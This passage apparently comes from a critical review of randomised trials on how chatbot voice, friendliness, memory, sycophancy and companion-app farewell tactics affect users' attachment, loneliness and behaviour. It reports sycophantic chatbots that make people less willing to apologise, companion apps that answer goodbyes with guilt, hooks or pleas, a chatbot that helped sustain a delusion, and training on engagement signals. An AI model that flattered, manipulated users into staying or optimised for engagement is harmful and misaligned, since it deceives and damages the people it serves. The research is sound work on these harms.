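The trial could easily have missed a small effect, so its finding of "no significant effect" does not show that voice is harmless. With about 327 people in each of the three groups, a simple comparison would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, though adjusting for first scores helps. However, participants first reported their dependence and problematic use after a week with the chatbot, when a voice could already have affected them, so adjusting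 for those scores would remove some of whatever effect the voice had in that week.

The randomised difference in minutes is clear but harder to interpret, because listening to an answer usually takes longer than reading it. Voice users may therefore have spent more time without being any more absorbed. Comparing the two voices avoids this problem. The engaging voice added 0.6 minutes a day relative to the other voice, which is weak evidence that a more expressive personality keeps people talking.

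The two trials' results are compatible, although one found that personality affects attachment and the other found no effect on dependence. Kirk and colleagues compared friendly chatbots with deliberately cold ones, with about 800 people in each group, whereas all the chatbots in the other trial were recognisably ChatGPT. Participants in that trial also started with an average dependence score of 1.45 on a scale whose minimum is 1, which suggests that the questions describe something more serious than occasional mild sadness.

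Neither trial included a randomised group without a chatbot. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people became slightly less lonely and socialised less over the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the time of year could explain this. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on social health. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 SD or more, which is large for a three-week intervention. Comparing a chatbot with word games also tests the chatbot as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of personality, voice or any other feature.

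### People and habits outside the trials

All the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were adults, whereas Adam Raine was 16 and Sewell Setzer 14. Researchers can't assume that a teenager, or a person in a crisis, would respond to a relationship-seeking chatbot as the average British adult did. A sample that matches the census will include some people with depression, and perhaps a few with a history of psychosis, but far too few to analyse separately.

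The trial was also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. Participants used the study's "Report Harm" button only for technical faults, which is consistent with none of the roughly 800 people with relationship-seeking chatbots having come to serious harm. Even if none did, the true rate could be nearly 4 in 1,000, because by a statistical rule of thumb the upper 95% limit for an event that happens to none of *n* people is about 3/*n*. In a product with 100 million users like the participants, that rate would mean serious harm to 375,000 people.

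Exposure was light in both trials. Twenty sessions of 5 to 10 minutes total 100 to 200 minutes over the month, and participants in the voice trial averaged about 150 minutes. Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT ran to over a million words in about the same period, which would take roughly 70 hours just to read. Some people have used the same companion chatbot for years. These trials would miss an effect that appears only after hundreds of hours, and neither can show whether the effects of four weeks' use would last or fade with longer use.

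The fixed schedule in the trial by Kirk and colleagues also limited how a feature could act. If a friendly chatbot does harm mainly by bringing people back late at night, a study that allows one short session each weekday will miss that harm. The schedule does avoid the error in the March analysis of voice, because it is the same for everyone, whatever their chatbot is like. The trial can therefore give a fair estimate of what friendliness does in a set amount of time, but not of its whole effect. To measure the whole effect, researchers would have to let people talk as much as they liked and then compare the assigned groups without adjusting for how long they talked.

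Participants didn't choose their chatbot, and most would probably not have sought out a companion. Before the trial, only 4% used AI every day for companionship, social contact or emotional support, which is about 80 people, or 16 at each level of relationship-seeking. The effect on people who want such a chatbot could be larger than average because they are lonelier, or smaller because they are used to it. Researchers could find out by asking people which version they would prefer, assigning versions at random anyway, and estimating the effect separately for those who wanted a friendly one. Kirk and colleagues asked what people wanted from an AI assistant, and classed 56% as enthusiasts for humanlike AI and 44% as sceptics. But enthusiasts in a paid study still differ from people who download a companion app after a divorce, and a trial would have to recruit people from the second group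 to measure the app's effect on them.

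## Randomised trials of memory

A chatbot that remembers its users could harm them by deepening their attachment to it, drawing out things they would otherwise keep to themselves, or carrying a false belief from one conversation into the next. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes how people start to confide in chatbots after building trust over time. A general-purpose assistant may therefore gather sensitive information even though nobody designed or tested it for mental health support. In tests with simulated users, memory also made many models more sycophantic.

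But memory might make people more guarded. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 people talked to a chatbot for a few minutes on each of two days. About half talked to a "friendly companion" that said it would remember them, and the rest to a "friendly stranger" that said it would forget. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger (about 5.9 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale). When the chatbot asked about hobbies first, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion. Neither chatbot had anything to remember in the first session, so the difference in comfort came from the promise to remember or from the persona that went with it.

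### Five days of advice

Akbulut and colleagues tested memory itself in their five-day trial by giving the chatbot summaries of earlier sessions (the memory group), an intake questionnaire (the questionnaire group) or no prior information (the control group). The memory group noticed the difference, rating the chatbot 0.80 points more personalised than the control group did on a seven-point scale. About 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out, at similar rates in all three groups, so dropout is less likely to have biased the results.

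The table compares the memory group with the control group. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors, without correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues | Difference with memory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot (seven-point scale, average of all sessions) | +0.03 | −0.23 to +0.28 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | +0.12 | −0.27 to +0.51 |
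| Regret about sharing information (seven-point scale) | +0.08 | −0.08 to +0.24 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | +0.48 | +0.06 to +0.90 |
| Personal disclosures counted in the text | +0.30 | +0.05 to +0.54 |

The researchers preregistered the first three outcomes and found no significant effect of memory on any of them. The last two results are exploratory.

After the fifth session, the researchers tested over-reliance by offering people a bonus for listing valid uses for a paperclip. They also showed everyone the same 20 suggestions from an AI assistant, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread. Because the suggestions were identical, the test measured whether a week with a chatbot that remembered them made people more trusting of unrelated advice. The measure is rough because one of the "impossible" uses was replacing a compass needle, which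 a magnetised paperclip can do. Accepting more of the plausible suggestions is hardly a harm, since those were good answers.

The disclosure result is more relevant. People whose chatbot had memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the control group did. But a Gemini model's count of the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts they revealed was about 10% higher than the control group's, and it rose faster over the week (p = 0.011). People may have revealed more without noticing, although the count doesn't measure how sensitive the extra disclosures were.

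These exploratory results call for caution because the researchers ran many tests. If a trial tests 20 outcomes that a feature doesn't affect, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One remedy is to require stronger evidence when making more comparisons. The trial had three groups, and so three pairs to compare, so the researchers multiplied the smallest of the three p-values by three. For average disclosures, this raised the p-value for memory against control from about 0.017 to 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

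For the preregistered outcomes, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among results declared significant. They did not correct the p-values for the faster rise in disclosures or for the plausible suggestions (p = 0.027), so either result could easily be a false alarm.

Only one registered difference from the control group remained significant after correction. People in the questionnaire group ended the trial 0.30 points more comfortable than the control group about asking a human expert for advice. The memory group showed no such difference, so a result for "personalisation" in general might not hold for memory.

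### A difference that came before any memories

After the first session, the memory group was already less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.003). The chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember, so memory can't have caused this. The paper's effect size of d = −0.35 comes from dividing the difference by how much one person's answers vary from day to day. Dividing by the full variation, including differences between people, gives roughly −0.23.

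In a footnote, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbots' instructions may explain the difference. Unlike the control chatbot, both personalised chatbots had instructions on how to tailor their replies. As printed in the paper, these instructions also included directions to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions, which the control instructions did not mention. The "memory" group's chatbot therefore differed from the control in its manner as well as its memory.

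Elsewhere, the paper suggests that people resisted advice because a chatbot that seemed to know them felt intrusive. That could explain the similar result in the questionnaire group (−0.39), but in the memory group the chatbot did not yet know anything about its users. Chance could also be the explanation. The two results support each other less than they appear to, because both personalised groups were compared with the same control group and would look reluctant if that group was unusually receptive.

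The first session shows what the instructions did without any memories. The gap between the memory and control groups then shrank by an estimated 0.02 points a session (p = 0.45), to about −0.26 by the fifth. If the instructions had the same effect in every session, memory itself contributed about +0.08 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the last session alone might have suggested that memory made people resist advice. A constant effect is doubtful, because instructions to personalise may do more once the chatbot has something to personalise with.

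Giving the control chatbot the same instructions and an empty summary throughout would have avoided much of this problem. The problem is less of a concern for the faster rise in disclosures, because the instructions did not change during the week.

### People noticed memory but did not like the chatbot more

In a four-week trial that also varied friendliness, Kirk and colleagues randomly gave 999 people a chatbot with memory and 997 a chatbot without it. GPT-4o summarised each conversation and later combined the daily summaries into weekly ones. The summaries included what the chatbot had said about its own identity, so the comparison reflects some persistence of the chatbot's persona as well as memory.

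On average, people whose chatbot had memory gave it 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, and people whose chatbot lacked memory gave it 33.0. But memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health after a month. It did shift ratings of the chatbot 3.0 points from tool towards friend, and it raised ratings of how conscious AI in general seems by 4.5 points. Both effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but they were about a fifth and two-fifths, respectively, of the size of the effects of a friendly personality.

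Some participants whose chatbots had no memory also thought the chatbot remembered them. Among them, those with relationship-seeking chatbots gave ratings 13.2 points higher than those with relationship-avoiding ones. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion of personalisation may explain why real memory added so little. The illusion also means that when someone harmed by a chatbot says it remembered everything about them, an investigator still needs to check whether memory was on.

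*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty. In the study, 24 students had ten short conversations with a voice chatbot. Students who felt that the chatbot remembered them well in one session tended to be more comfortable confiding in it in the next. But every student had the same memory system, and their ratings of it depended partly on how familiar and enjoyable earlier sessions had felt. Half of the rating came from a question about whether the chatbot understood them. The study therefore links disclosure to a feeling about the relationship, and can't show what would happen if the company removed the memory feature.

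Memory can seem to have a larger effect when people see a chatbot both with and without it. In *Not Forgotten*, Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) showed 43 people two videos of a talking robot head. In one it suggested ordering pizza, and in the other it suggested the viewer's favourite comfort food. People rated the second version about 0.6 standard deviations warmer and more trustworthy, and no more disturbing. Participants in the month-long trial each had only one version, as most users do, so they couldn't compare generic replies with personal ones. The video results are therefore compatible with memory making little difference to how much people like a chatbot they use every day.

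The published effects of memory in the trial by Kirk and colleagues are also averages over friendly and cold chatbots. If memory deepened attachment only to friendly ones, the average would understate memory's effect on users of a companion app.

### Remembering a user's sleep and heart rate

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) reported a four-week study of a chatbot that remembers data about the user's body. Thirty people wore a ring that recorded their sleep, heart rate and activity, and their chatbot used summaries of these data and of past conversations. Another 30 had a chatbot that used only the conversation summary. The study therefore tested adding bodily data to an existing memory, and did not compare having memory with having none.

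The study was not randomised. People joined a group according to which flyer they answered, whether a ring was available and how many places were left, and one of the flyers advertised the ring. The ring group's average stress score fell significantly, from 23.9 to 20.5 on a 40-point scale, while the other group's fell from 22.4 to 21.6, which was not significant. Testing whether the ring data helped requires comparing the two falls. The difference between them was 2.3 points in the researchers' model, with a 95% interval from 4.8 points in the ring group's favour to 0.1 against it, so it was not significant. The ring group also started with higher stress, so its scores had more room to drift back towards the average.

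With 30 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.74 standard deviations, or about 3.5 points. It had a 48% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which would still be a substantial benefit. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that bodily data make no difference.

The comparison chatbot had a summary of past conversations but mentioned an earlier event in only 0.5% of sessions. Only transcripts can show whether a chatbot used its memory, since a product's settings show at most that memory was on.

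### What a null result can rule out

A null result means the data are compatible with no effect. A reader can check whether they are also compatible with a harmful effect by deciding how large an effect would matter and seeing whether the confidence interval excludes it.

In the five-day trial, the growth in closeness is more informative than the average difference, which includes the first session, when memory could not yet have an effect. Without memory, closeness rose by 0.15 points a session, or 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. With memory, it rose an estimated 0.03 points a session faster, with an interval from about −0.03 to +0.09. Over the week, memory could therefore have reduced closeness by 0.1 points or increased it by nearly 0.4, which is more than half the rise seen without memory. The trial makes a dramatic effect unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one that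 could matter if it continued for months.

The month-long trial is more precise. With about 1,000 people in each group, even a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. The trial's null result on health is good evidence that this kind of memory does not noticeably change the average person's health in a month of short conversations.

Neither trial lasted long enough for the chatbot to remember much about its users. In the five-day trial, people talked for 75 to 100 minutes in total, and the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations in only four of the five sessions. A commercial product can collect years of details about a user's family, illness and fears. People might become more attached as this record grows, or they might get used to it, and nobody can tell which by extrapolating from the first week.

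The trials' summaries may also have been safer than the memory in some products. Akbulut and colleagues had a model write a neutral account of each conversation as well as a list of facts about the user. That account may have preserved the chatbot's objections better than the commercial system that Bensal and colleagues tested. The trial's chatbot also had instructions not to say it had a summary and to use personal details subtly, so a companion app that asks about a user's divorce every morning could have a stronger effect.

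Other trials often can't fill these gaps because they don't report what the chatbot remembered. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with another person, but notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot kept any memory between sessions.

About a quarter of the people in the five-day trial reported a disability or long-term health condition, and the month-long trial recruited a cross-section of British adults, so their results don't apply only to healthy volunteers. The study of bodily data, however, excluded people with a clinical mental health diagnosis or substantial distress. None of the three studies reports how memory affected people with a history of psychosis or a recent suicide attempt, and that effect can't be inferred from an average over everyone else.

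Google DeepMind employs all the researchers who ran the five-day trial, and Google sells chatbots that personalise their answers. A null result suits the company, and choosing a short trial and mild outcomes makes one more likely. However, the researchers registered their main outcomes in advance, published the chatbots' instructions and disclosed the awkward difference in the first session. The month-long trial, led by academic and government researchers, also found little effect of memory on its main outcomes. Bias is therefore an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, though both trials were limited by short exposure.

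### Memory and psychiatric crises

No trial has tested whether memory carries a delusion from one conversation to the next. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed what appear to be the same chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected. It found that the chatbot's earlier messages, through their influence on its later ones, did the most to sustain delusions within a conversation. This could happen without a memory feature. Memory might extend the influence to a new conversation, but the study did not compare users with and without the feature.

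The user can also carry the belief from one conversation to the next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 documented cases of people who became confident in outlandish beliefs after extended chatbot use, and simulates how this could happen even to a perfectly rational user. If a chatbot half convinces someone on Monday, that person will still be half convinced on Tuesday, even if the chatbot has no record of the conversation. Chatbot memory would add to the harm only if it strengthened the belief more than the user's own retelling would.

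Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to discuss a harmless, plausible but wrong theory, such as one about how aeroplanes fly, with memory randomly turned on or off. They could measure how confident the volunteers were in the theory each day for two weeks, then correct the error. None of the trials above measured whether a false belief of this kind lasted or grew. The closest result is the small rise in how conscious AI seemed to participants.

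It is also untested whether memory makes a crisis more likely or more severe. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) argues that Sarai, a companion chatbot, helped sustain the delusions of a man named Chail, who planned to kill the Queen at Windsor Castle. By its account, Sarai affirmed his beliefs and helped him refine the plan. The case makes it plausible that a chatbot can sustain a delusion, but it can't show whether Chail would have abandoned the plan if Sarai had not remembered it from one day to the next. The month-long trial could not detect such a rare event either.

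Memory might instead protect some people, since a stored diagnosis could make the chatbot more cautious. In simulated conversations by Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, some models became safer when given more of the history. Whether this happens with real patients is unknown, because no trial described here randomly assigned people with a serious mental illness to a chatbot with or without a record of their illness.

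## Randomised trials of sycophancy and of tactics that prolong a conversation

A chatbot can flatter someone in its first reply or press them to stay the first time they say goodbye, so researchers can test these behaviours in a single session, whereas memory takes weeks to build up. They have found much larger effects than in the memory trials, though mostly on opinions and intentions recorded minutes later.

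### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a reply that endorsed the poster's behaviour or one that agreed with the readers. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a live chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

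Participants then rated how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much sycophancy changed these ratings, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment by Cheng and colleagues | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
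| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own conflicts. The second experiment reused the machine-like replies from the first with new participants, so it partly replicates the first, though the same team ran both.

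People also preferred the replies that made them less willing to make amends. In the live chat, they rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. They apparently did not notice the flattery. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants judged both kinds of chatbot equally objective, and that the sycophantic replies seldom told users outright that they were right but defended them in neutral, academic-sounding language.

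Warmth probably does not explain these results. The first experiment varied warm wording independently of sycophancy, and the wording had no significant effect on either judgement. Kirk and colleagues could not separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy in their trial of relationship-seeking, because the friendlier chatbots were presumably also more sycophantic.

Accuracy is harder to rule out as an explanation, because in the imagined disputes the sycophantic reply also gave the verdict that the forum's readers considered wrong. Researchers could test this by adding disputes in which the poster had behaved well but the chatbot blamed them. If people accepted undeserved blame as readily as undeserved approval, the cause would be their trust in the chatbot's verdict rather than the flattery. In the live chat, nobody independently judged who was at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025)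 deliberately sought ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have had little to apologise for.

The experiments also lacked a neutral chatbot. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that, in the imagined disputes, the sycophantic model was compared with one instructed to be critical but polite. The difference between the groups could therefore mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval.

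The missing baseline affects how much harm can be attributed to sycophancy. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, and an exploratory analysis found that 75% apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. The share who did neither was therefore twice as high in the sycophantic group (50% compared with 25%). By the formula for the probability of causation, sycophancy was responsible for about half of that group's letters without an apology or admission of fault, but only in comparison with a chatbot that criticised the writer. The proportion could be much lower in comparison with a neutral chatbot.

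Writing a letter for a study is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but it demands little of the writer, and the letters in the imagined disputes had no recipient. To find out whether sycophancy damages relationships, researchers could ask both people in a real conflict a month later whether they had made up.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models without human participants and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questions the choice of highly rated online comments and expert responses as the human standard (quoted in the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026). In their response, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single standard is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, but add that judgements from paid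 online workers gave similar results. They leave open whether friends would side with the user more or less often than strangers. The dispute is about how unusual the chatbots' behaviour is, and doesn't affect the randomised comparison of its effects on people.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot and tested repeated exposure. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots used a version of GPT-4o from before the sycophantic update of April 2025. Those given a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, choosing from topics on which uncritical support might be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

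People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the chatbot was also weaker, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They did not spend detectably less time with others, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt other people understood them, in their intellectual humility or in whether they rated themselves above average.

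Feeling understood by the chatbot was the only measure taken after each conversation that increased over the three weeks. It rose in both the sycophantic and neutral groups, but faster in the sycophantic one. The chatbots kept no record of earlier conversations, so memory can't explain the increase. People's mood and their certainty in their own views stayed flat or declined slightly. The shift towards the chatbot as a source of advice appeared early and persisted, so the trial doesn't show that it would grow with longer use.

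The result on social satisfaction warrants some caution. The outcome was exploratory, although the researchers had registered it in advance and the result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, while satisfaction was apparently measured in the surveys in between. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied than they would have been without a chatbot, or the neutral chatbot made them more satisfied.

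Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because the chatbot seemed to understand them almost as well as the people in their lives did. In their analysis, the narrowing gap between the two accounted for 41% of the effect. But the study didn't randomise how well understood people felt, so this part of the evidence is observational. Someone who had quarrelled with her friends that week might report both that they didn't understand her and that seeing them was unsatisfying.

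Another possibility is that sycophantic advice turned people against whoever they had the conflict with. The team tested this in a separate study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to a neutral one. The study measured different outcomes from the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so it is not a failed replication. But its results are consistent with the suspicion that criticism from the non-sycophantic chatbot produced part of the earlier effects.

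The neutral chatbot may also have differed from the others in more than sycophancy. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone, but a second step removed validating language from the neutral one's replies and could have removed ordinary kindness as well as agreement. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was also more self-focused and less considerate of others, so people who followed it might have had worse encounters with their friends even if the flattery had no effect on them.

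In another experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels and chose which chatbot they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is better evidence of a preference than the ratings collected by Cheng and colleagues, whose participants each saw only one kind of reply.

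A difference of a fifth of a point in satisfaction is much less serious than an injury, though Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users. They found no sign that the trial's main effects were concentrated among people with weak social networks or high trust in AI. A lonely minority is therefore less likely to explain the average effect, but the trial was not designed to study people in a crisis.

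### "Before you go"

A chatbot can also keep people talking by responding to a goodbye with guilt or a hook. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. The companion used a manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies to the goodbye on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. It never did so on Flourish, an app designed for well-being. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. Across all six apps, the figure is 31%.

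The audit shows how the apps behaved towards a simulated user, but not whether anyone designed them to behave that way or how real people respond. To measure the response, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, the researchers' own companion chatbot. They then told participants to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with a polite farewell or one of five tactics taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

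In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these replies in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
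| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The hook worked best and did not significantly increase intention to quit, so a company looking only at engagement and complaints would have little reason to remove it. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

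Anger statistically accounted for some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for the extra time, which suggests that people wrote brief rebukes. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hook. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. About three-quarters of those people restated their intention to leave, and some were polite even to a chatbot that had "grabbed" them.

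The comparison does not isolate the effect of emotional manipulation, because the hook also left something unsaid that participants had to send another message to hear, while the polite farewell closed the conversation. An unemotional offer, such as "Before you go, would you like a summary?", might have kept people almost as long. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than users who had chosen to leave.

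The extra time is also small. Users stayed an average of about 40 seconds longer than after a polite farewell, weighting each tactic by how often the apps used it. In the researchers' data on real conversations, users said goodbye 11.5% to 23.2% of the time. Someone who talks to a companion once a day, says goodbye 23% of the time and gets a tactic in 37% of the replies to those goodbyes would spend about 21 extra minutes a year. Heavy users would spend more, but any serious harm from these messages probably comes from something other than the added time.

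Guilt is one possible outcome to measure. In interviews reported in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that repeatedly expressed needs, which made the users feel responsible for the companions' well-being. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, quote a user who felt bad about replacing a companion's pleas with a newly generated reply, because it seemed like ignoring what "she" had said. The two papers quote an identical line from a chatbot, so they probably share some data. Neither paper can show how common such guilt is or what it leads to. De Freitas and colleagues found no role for guilt after a single 15-minute chat with a stranger, but this is weak evidence about users who have had the same companion for a year. De Freitas and colleagues leave psychological harm to future research.

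### Taking a suspected cause away

If a feature causes harm, removing it or adding one that counteracts it should reduce the harm. In August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). The company said it measured success by return visits, not session length. A reminder could therefore shorten each session without reducing how often people return, so a trial would need to measure both.

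Unlike a break, making a chatbot harder to use can prolong a conversation. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately awkward ones. One required prompts of at least 20 words, another gave only one sentence per reply, and a third answered only with questions. All six gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own, and most helped them remember what they had written, but all six also increased their workload and the time they took. The task took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the 20-word minimum. People sent an average of 6.0 messages to the one-sentence chatbot, compared with 2.1 to the ordinary one.

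If time spent with a chatbot is itself harmful, these restrictions could make things worse. People also got around them, for instance by padding a prompt with repeated letters. The study used writing tasks and did not measure loneliness or dependence, so it can't show how the restrictions would affect someone seeking comfort.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the whole product. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day, and used software to block more than 30 of them. Relative to the one-day group, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the 14-day group (p = 0.03), and in-person interactions rose by 0.18. The abstract also lists a significant increase in time spent socialising, but the average increase in the results was not significant (p =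 0.077). The gap between the groups in socialising time did widen significantly over the two weeks. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

Participants knew how long they had to give up AI, and people who expected a break to do them good might have reported feeling less lonely for that reason. Using a one-day group for comparison reduces this problem, because everyone gave up AI for at least a day, but doesn't remove it.

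Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. However, 76% of the 14-day group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, so the respondents may no longer have been comparable. The 14-day group also reported still using AI less, so the difference may reflect continued restraint more than a lasting benefit from the original break.

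The trial removed all of ChatGPT's features at once, so it can't identify which one was responsible. But its participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. If that explains the fall in loneliness, ChatGPT had made these people lonelier by being useful, and a version without flattery or pleas to keep talking would have had the same effect.

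## Companies' own A/B tests and training for engagement

Companies can test a feature with A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product on live users. These tests can include far more people than researchers can recruit, and those people already use the product for their own reasons. An A/B test has the strengths of a randomised trial, but the company decides what to measure and is often the only one to see the results.

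### How an A/B test works

A company deciding whether to release a new version of its model can randomly assign a small share of users to that version and a similar share to the current one. Each user keeps the same version throughout the test. The company compares the groups on measures such as the share of users who return the next day, then applies a decision rule, such as releasing the new version if significantly more people return. Users usually don't know they are in a test, so their expectations are unlikely to affect the result, as they could when people knew they were giving up AI for two weeks.

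*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 A/B tests a year, and a typical test lasts between three days and three months. Companies care more about effects over quarters and years, but they can't wait that long for each decision, so they extrapolate from the early results.

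When a company runs many tests, some apparent successes are due to chance. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) warns that a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance that the result is false. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 ideas work, and its tests detect 80 of them. About 22 of the 900 useless ideas will also look like significant improvements, so 22% of the apparent successes are false. The risk is higher in small tests. In one published test, 12 of 75 visitors responded to a new web page, compared with 3 of 82 for the old one, a 337% increase in the response rate. Kohavi and colleagues put the chance that this result was false at 63%, even on generous assumptions. An internal slide saying that a feature "significantly" raised engagement may therefore be weaker evidence in a lawsuit than it appears.

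### From measurement to training target

A company can also use its engagement data to train the chatbot. Chai Research, which runs an app offering chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, described an early version of this. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked in three steps:

1. They recorded what users did after each reply, such as sending another message or pressing a button to get a different reply.
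2. They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these reactions.
3. They had the chatbot draft four replies at each turn and sent the user the one that the reward model scored highest.

Nobody had to judge whether a reply was good for the user. One scheme counted the last reply in a conversation as a failure because the user did not answer it. If a user got the comfort they wanted and went to bed, the reward model learned to give low scores to replies like the one that had comforted them.

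Chai tested the method on live users. Most tests tracked conversations for about 12 hours, but one followed new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes in the 30-day test relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| Reaction the reward model predicted | Length of conversations | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
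| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have returned on day 30, the best version would have brought back about 13%.

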